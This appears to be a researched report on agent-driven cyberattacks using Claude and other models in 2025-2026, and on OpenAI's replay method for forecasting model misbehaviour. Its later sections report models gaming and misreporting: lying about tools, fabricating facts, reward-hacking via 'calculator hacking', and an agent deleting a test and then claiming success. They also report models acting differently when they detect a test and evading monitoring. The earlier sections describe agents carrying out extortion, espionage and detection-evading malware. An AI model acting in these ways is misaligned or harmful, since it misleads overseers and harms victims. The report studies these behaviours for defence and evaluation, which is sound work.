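In the early abuse reports, hackers asked a model for advice, translations or code and then carried out the attack themselves. In August 2025, developers began to describe attackers who handed much of the attack to the model. Attackers could do this by using AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Over the next 15 months, developers changed their view of who could mount a serious cyberattack and which steps AI made easier.

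### One criminal, 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal organisations' data, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped with live break-ins, and copied and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

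Anthropic concluded that the complexity of an attack no longer showed how skilled the attacker was. Other cases in the report supported this. People with few technical skills had used Claude to develop ransomware, the step that held back the novice in our ransom example. North Korean workers were holding remote jobs at technology companies although they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI. In 2024, Google had seen North Koreans use Gemini to apply for such jobs. In Anthropic's data, 87% of the workers' activity was programming, so Claude was now helping them do the job itself.

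The extortion case also exposed a problem with counting attackers. Suppose a criminal can attack two victims a month and succeeds with one in ten. With an agent, the same criminal can attack 17 a month at the same success rate, so successful attacks rise from 0.2 to 1.7 a month. But if N in the formula N × (P₁ − P₀) × H is the number of people who try, the added harm is zero, because the chance that an attempt succeeds has not changed. The formula gives the right answer only if the analyst counts attempts and lets their number rise with AI, which Murray and colleagues describe as "volume uplift". A capability evaluation that scores one attack at a time would not measure this increase.

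Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier for this kind of operation and shared technical clues with other companies. It published the criminal's demands but didn't say whether anyone paid, so the case is much better evidence of how the operation worked than of how much harm it did.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by an agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

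The group built a system around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Claude mapped each target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

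Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both, the person accounted for about 3% to 5% of the working time.

A person had directed the August operation throughout, whereas people mainly supervised this one. Unlike in the August case, the attackers were well funded and professionally organised, so the agent mainly saved them staff time. They relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers already use, and their own code mostly connected those tools to Claude. A test of whether a model can invent a new hacking method would therefore have missed what made the campaign unusual.

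Claude's errors also limited the operation. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Why outsiders doubted the account

Some security researchers were sceptical because they could check almost nothing in the report. Companies that expose a hacking campaign often publish technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used, so that others can search their own records for them. Anthropic published none, named no victims and did not explain why it thought the Chinese state was involved. It said it based the 80% to 90% estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not show the calculation. It also had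 a commercial interest, since it used the report to argue that defenders should adopt AI, which it sells.

Parts of the report run against that interest. Anthropic admitted that the group had deceived Claude for long enough to launch its campaign, and that Claude had invented results. It also said it had notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations, which could have contradicted a false account. Protecting victims would justify leaving out their names, but would hardly explain omitting every technical detail.

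Indicators of compromise would have helped others confirm that the break-ins happened and perhaps who was behind them. They could not have shown how much of the work the agent did, because the evidence for that is in Anthropic's logs. An outsider would have to read a sample of those logs to check the main claim.

### What 832 banned accounts showed

A single campaign can't show whether attackers in general are changing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail about what the attacker had done.

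The researchers summarized each account's activity, listed the methods involved and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

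| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Hiding files or code from detection | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for an attack. Four tactics that usually come late in an attack (moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, extracting data and doing damage) together made up 8.7% of all observations.

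The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the intended harm, and the actual or potential impact. The usual risk formula multiplies its factors, so the result is zero if an attacker builds working malware but investigators know of no victim. Adding the factors still gives such a case a score. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score only ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

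The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. Of all the techniques, moving through a network was the best sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

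The attackers' skill mattered less than investigators would have expected. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The score also differed little between the chat window, the API and Claude Code, which 80% of the attackers had used.

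The espionage group from 2025 got the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It differed from them in its scaffolding, the software around the model that let the model carry out successive steps without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so an analyst who relied on the catalogue alone would have rated the most dangerous attacker in the study as medium-risk. Anthropic has since been discussing changes with MITRE.

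### How far the sample can be trusted

The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so its percentages don't describe attackers in general. This matters most for the rise from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, and we can estimate how much detection would have to improve to explain all of it.

Suppose that each half of the year had 1,000 low-risk attackers and 300 higher-risk ones, and that Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk group each time. If it caught 100 higher-risk attackers in the first half, they would make up 33% of the accounts it caught. For that share to reach 56% in the second half with no change in the attackers, Anthropic would have to catch 255 of the 300, raising its detection rate for that group from 33% to 85% in six months while its rate for the low-risk group stayed the same. That seems unlikely, but a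 smaller improvement could still explain a good part of the increase.

The risk categories may also exaggerate the change. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed similar. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (a figure assumed for illustration), an average rise of about six points would move the share from 33% to 56%. The average attacker may therefore have become only somewhat more dangerous.

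The figures for particular techniques depend on what Anthropic's systems detect. Requests for malware are fairly easy to recognise, but commands for exploring a network can look like an administrator's ordinary work, so the true gap could be much smaller than the reported one between 67.3% and 6.5%. Attackers might also write their malware with Claude and then use an open-weight model for the break-in.

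The comparison of 16 techniques with 20 has a similar problem. It counts only what people asked Claude to do, and a skilled hacker may do many other things without help. The comparison is good evidence that unskilled people can get help with a wide range of techniques, but not that they are nearly as capable as experts. The study also doesn't measure how often the attacks worked.

Anthropic nevertheless updated its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and began developing ways to detect agents that carry out several steps on their own. On its most capable models it now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware. A programme lets vetted security professionals continue with work that could help either attackers or defenders.

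### Small groups with many agents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Anthropic found that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Free software that anyone could download now provided much of the same scaffolding. In most of the cyber cases, Claude carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

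One group matched public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, hackers linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, changed the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forced attackers to spend time building new ones. This defence slows attackers much less when an agent rebuilds the tools automatically.

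Criminals thought to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, used AI agents in one case to go from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A lone French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe, and obtained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

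Anthropic summed this up by saying that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases support a narrower version of that claim. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The French activist had built a custom scanning tool. These people were less experienced than state hackers, but they weren't novices. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how often amateurs succeed.

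The 2026 cases also made access to AI part of the threat model. Attackers stole the keys that let companies use Claude and used them for their own operations. A stolen key is worth money, gives the attacker computing at the owner's expense, and makes the activity look like the owner's. The activist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

### Google's series, from productivity to autonomy

Ten months after its reassuring report of January 2025, Google described five malicious programs with unusual AI features, three of which attackers had used in real operations. Hackers working for the Russian government used one of these three against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, the program got commands from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, through Hugging Face's service, probably with stolen credentials. The developers of the leading American models would have had no record of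 this activity.

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. This one let someone who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a widely used administration tool. Criminals planned to use it against many victims, but Google found it and warned the software's makers, which may have prevented the attacks.

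Google's evidence that AI was involved came from the style of the code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating. This evidence is circumstantial, although Google expressed high confidence. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, but language models are getting better at spotting them.

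The September edition focused less on new flaws and more on speed. CyberInsider reported Google's finding that one criminal group had used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and launch a mass credential theft in less than six hours. The group stole thousands of credentials. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* concluded that small groups could now work at a scale once associated with states. Google had still not seen anyone use agents for an entire zero-day attack, from finding the flaw to exploiting it against real targets.

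By 16 November Google had published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Its main evidence for the title's claim was a server that an attacker had left exposed. According to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the server ran a group of agents that compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit, without needing a person. The server also held data stolen from victims.

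This doesn't contradict the September finding, because the agents were exploiting flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. But speed matters a great deal with such flaws. If 1,000 firms install an update at a steady rate over ten days, an attacker who needs five days to write an exploit finds 500 firms still exposed. An agent that needs half a day finds 950, nearly twice as many, without having to discover a new flaw.

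Markovic also reports, from Google's September analysis, that zero-day exploits reached 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but it is one month's figure, and the count doesn't separate the flaws attackers found with AI from the rest. Defenders are also receiving large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work, much as Claude's invented findings had caused problems for the spies a year earlier.

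### Mythos Preview and evidence from tests

While investigators were tracing how criminals used models already on sale, Anthropic was learning about the risks of a new one through testing. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at a level that Guru and colleagues describe as approaching that of the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic held back general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that defenders could use the model first. By June 2026 it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

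Records of misuse could not have provided that warning. Attackers had never had access to the model, and those using older models mostly wanted help with malware, concealment and stolen data. A developer that waited for evidence from use would have had little reason to treat the search for new flaws as urgent.

Holding the model back also makes the warning harder to check. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or its Fable models, and credited the models' safeguards. But limited access to Mythos would also have kept the number of cases low, and investigators may have missed some. We therefore can't infer from this report how much damage an unrestricted release would have done.

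Misuse of other models shows that criminals wanted more capable ones. One Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system and then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The case fits developers' assumption that attackers would seek out the most capable models.

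The tests and the misuse records differed on where AI helps an attacker. In its September report, Anthropic said that commentators had concentrated on exploits, but that the risk was greater across the whole attack, where AI let people work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The tests and records differed partly because a laboratory can easily score whether a model finds a flaw and produces a working exploit, but a test that includes stolen keys, 17 victims at once, a terabyte of data to sort and a ransom to negotiate is much harder to set up.

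The difference also reflects the models involved. Investigators studied people using older models with safeguards, while Anthropic's testers studied a stronger model that the public did not have. Both accounts can therefore be right. Ordinary criminals mainly gain the ability to attempt more attacks and finish them sooner. A model like Mythos could matter more for the worst cases, since a new flaw in widely used software can expose many organisations through no fault of their own.

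By the autumn, the use of AI to carry out whole attacks and its use to search for flaws had begun to overlap. The Chinese-speaking group with the student members used models that Anthropic had already released to run agents around the clock, looking for flaws in security products. In one month the agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. A threat model that covered only whole attacks, or only the search for flaws, would have left out part of this group's activity.

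### Corroboration from outside the companies

Anthropic's September report addressed some complaints about its report on the 2025 campaign. It included indicators for several cases and named the attackers' malware. It also noted that Microsoft had published its own account, in July, of a method the Russian group used to steal data through hotel wifi. Microsoft's account gave outsiders a second source for part of that case. Part of the study of 832 accounts had appeared in Verizon's annual data breach report, but this added little independent support because the data were Anthropic's.

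Reports from victims provided better corroboration. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software originally built for security testing. The most prominent example was ARTEX. The FBI had warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. ARTEX was also reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

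These agencies don't depend on the AI companies' logs, and their findings support the general picture of agents that carry out attacks quickly and cheaply. The findings don't confirm the details of the 2025 espionage campaign, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed from the logs that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in it.

The British agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The difference was that the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. Google had reported "no new capabilities" in January 2025, but the same finding was less reassuring now that it came with a marked rise in attacks, because more attempts at familiar methods can do a lot of damage.

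Evidence on new flaws was less clear. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and to the Linux project fixing more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The large number of discoveries was consistent with what Anthropic's tests had led it to expect from stronger models, but the attacks still mostly relied on old weaknesses.

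The agencies' evidence is also biased, because agent software is currently noisy, which makes these attacks easier to notice than a careful intrusion by an expert. If attackers make it quieter, reported incidents could fall while attacks rise. The NCSC also attributed the low cost of these attacks to capable open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Developers' own records cover both poorly, so reports from victims will probably matter more as these attacks spread.

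The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen so far. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the best defences come late in the attack chain. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, as AI finds flaws in new software before it ships.

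## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations, 2026

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed what a new model could do for a skilled attacker, but could not show how often a model would lie, flatter people or break its rules when millions of people used it for everyday tasks. Developers usually learned that after release, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update in 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating these rates before release, called Deployment Simulation. The unreleased model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model.

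### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps, here for a released model Y and a candidate X:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
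3. Run an automated audit of X's replies to look for faults that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each fault on the list and have another model apply it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, apply the same grading prompts to X's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a holiday budget and, after a few exchanges, asked what the flights would cost. The replay keeps the conversation up to that question and replaces GPT-5.2's answer with a new one from GPT-5.4. The grader then checks whether GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have searched for prices. If it did so in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations, OpenAI would forecast 20 such answers per 100,000 after release.

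Ordinary safety tests can't produce that number, because a failure rate on prompts chosen to cause trouble can't be converted into the share of all conversations that go wrong. A random sample of real messages also contains situations nobody thought to write a test for.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5-series models. It removed identifying information and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, chats with file attachments, and all traffic from OpenAI staff, business customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore describe only consumer chat.

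The list had 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful or banned content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer and the user want, such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

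OpenAI publicly registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they couldn't fit the forecasts to the results. But the main results come from forecasts completed after release, and the team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 entirely after the fact.

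Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with a set of hard test prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions, which were real messages that had provoked misbehaviour before. The hard prompts covered nine kinds of banned content, which gave 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 comparisons the results were closer, with the simulation right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

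Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model in the comparison failed any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. A test that every model passes can't show a change in either direction.

The figure of 12 out of 13 overstates how useful the simulation is before release, because it covers only changes that turned out to be large, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be. A more useful measure is how often the simulation was right when it forecast a large change. By the published rates, it forecast about a dozen changes of at least 1.5-fold and got the direction of two wrong. That is accurate enough to justify a closer look whenever it forecasts a large change.

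Forecasting the exact rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the simulation with a much simpler method, which was to assume that the model would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

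| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

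Someone who assumed no change would have forecast concealed uncertainty almost exactly, and fabricated facts much more accurately than the simulation did. But they would have missed that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which the simulation forecast almost exactly.

The simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but a few large misses made its average score slightly worse. A method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66). Many of the two models' rates were close, so assuming no change was a good guess. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

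The simulation did better against the hard prompts, with closer estimates for 6 of 9 kinds of content. The count was 8 of 9 before the team corrected a mistake in its calculations for the hard prompts. Because it made the correction after seeing the results, the team doesn't treat this comparison as confirmed. The team also reported a copying error that had made the no-change method look worse than it was.

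### Why some forecasts missed

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies was 21 times too low. In 700,000 replies, it implied about 12 cases, while the observed rate implied about 246. The forecast also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000, but the rate rose.

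A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users start sending different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on real GPT-5.4 conversations. Here the model and the messages both match real use, so any remaining error must come from the replay. They then compared this with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. Only the messages differ between the two replays, so the gap between them shows how much the change in messages matters.

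Most of the largest errors came from the replay itself. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. The fix may well help, but the published chat forecasts can't show by how much.

Changes in users' messages had a smaller effect over these releases. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that. The team concluded that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

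But replay can forecast only how a new model would respond to the old model's users. If a much stronger model attracts more hackers, or people start giving it jobs they would never have given its predecessor, the old conversations won't reflect this. The method can help to estimate how the model responds to a misuse attempt, but not how the number of attempts will change. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

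The method also tests one reply at a time. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but some of the worst harms of 2025 built up over weeks. The forecasts were too low for the two behaviours closest to those harms. Encouragement of emotional reliance was three times as common as forecast, and replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs occurred at 5.2 per 100,000, compared with a forecast of 3.1. The single-reply design may not be the reason, since the replay software caused large errors elsewhere. Still, a developer worried about another episode like the sycophantic update shouldn't rely on this forecast alone.

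None of these comparisons would reveal errors by the graders. A grader that misses half the lies before release will probably miss half afterwards, so the forecast will look accurate. Some grading prompts also depend on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the reasoning shows that the model did not believe what it told the user. If future models reason less openly, the graders will find fewer such cases even if the models are no more honest.

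A retrospective test showed that the audit for unknown faults would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. This is the audit's one success, and OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. Calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, though, so the test doesn't show that the audit would catch a rare fault.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

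Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, because they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will check or score its work.

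| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The model also identified coding and mathematics tests, and its success rate was between 98.9% and 100% on every kind of ordinary test. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

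These results are good evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests, but the experiment was easier than a real forecast in one way. GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing. Before a release, the new model would be continuing conversations that contain another model's replies, and the change of style might be a clue that it is being tested.

Other research suggests that models are getting better at recognising tests and less likely to say so. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its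 predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who counted only such remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

By June 2026, Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) traces the finding to Neo Research, which tested Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models. Awareness can also ruin a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and then decrypted the answers.

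Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model also changes its behaviour, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when they added it, which would mean that ordinary tests make models look safer than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, November 2026) found the opposite for agents. It studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real work.

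Hsu and Arnesen traced this to what the models thought the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the score just as clearly in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that believes a safety test is about finishing the job quickly might ignore a warning that it would have heeded when working for a customer.

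A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models may fit this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the models on a task that offered an easy chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line told the models both that this was a test and what it measured, so it isn't clear which part mattered. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

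Anthropic has tried to measure the effect from inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. They found this in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. This is a serious objection, because nobody can correct the test results without that estimate. The error can go either way, so developers can't assume that a model will behave somewhat worse in use than it did in the tests. OpenAI has started to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in use directly.

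### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot. It may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, because the model could leak data or break something during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex running on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet deployed, redo the last stage of each. When GPT-5.5 ran a command, a copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the result. To make the results realistic, they gave that copy the record of the original task, the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

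They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. This doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic, because a more capable judge might still spot the difference.

The better evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated tasks as in the real ones. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper gives the GPT-5.5 figures only as forecasts, so they don't yet show that the method can predict how a new agent will behave.

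### WildChat and outside evaluators

Most outside evaluators can't use the method as OpenAI does because they have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. Its chats date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real-world misalignment rates.

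The old chats were more useful than the researchers had expected. In the main paper's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, and forecasts from recent private data by a factor of 1.75. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although that fault did not exist when people wrote the messages. But the errors varied widely, and Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to a factor of about 11 to include 95% of the forecasts. WildChat forecasts correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

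Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty. Errors were about 37 times as large for faults in agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job, as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents.

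Public records of agents' work are beginning to fill this gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and the group's own traffic. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. The study doesn't forecast how a new agent would behave, but its sessions could supply the starting points for a replay.

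Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier comparison, the ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke dangerous behaviour. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

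Outside evaluators can use WildChat to get a rough idea of which everyday faults are common in a model and which models have more of them. Estimating the rate of a fault in a model from a company other than OpenAI is riskier. Sheahan and Carroll knew the size of their errors only because OpenAI let them see the real rates, and WildChat may predict OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of conversations with earlier ones. Other developers could show how well it predicts their own models by publishing the same comparison, as Williams and colleagues encourage them to do.

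### What a million clean replies can prove

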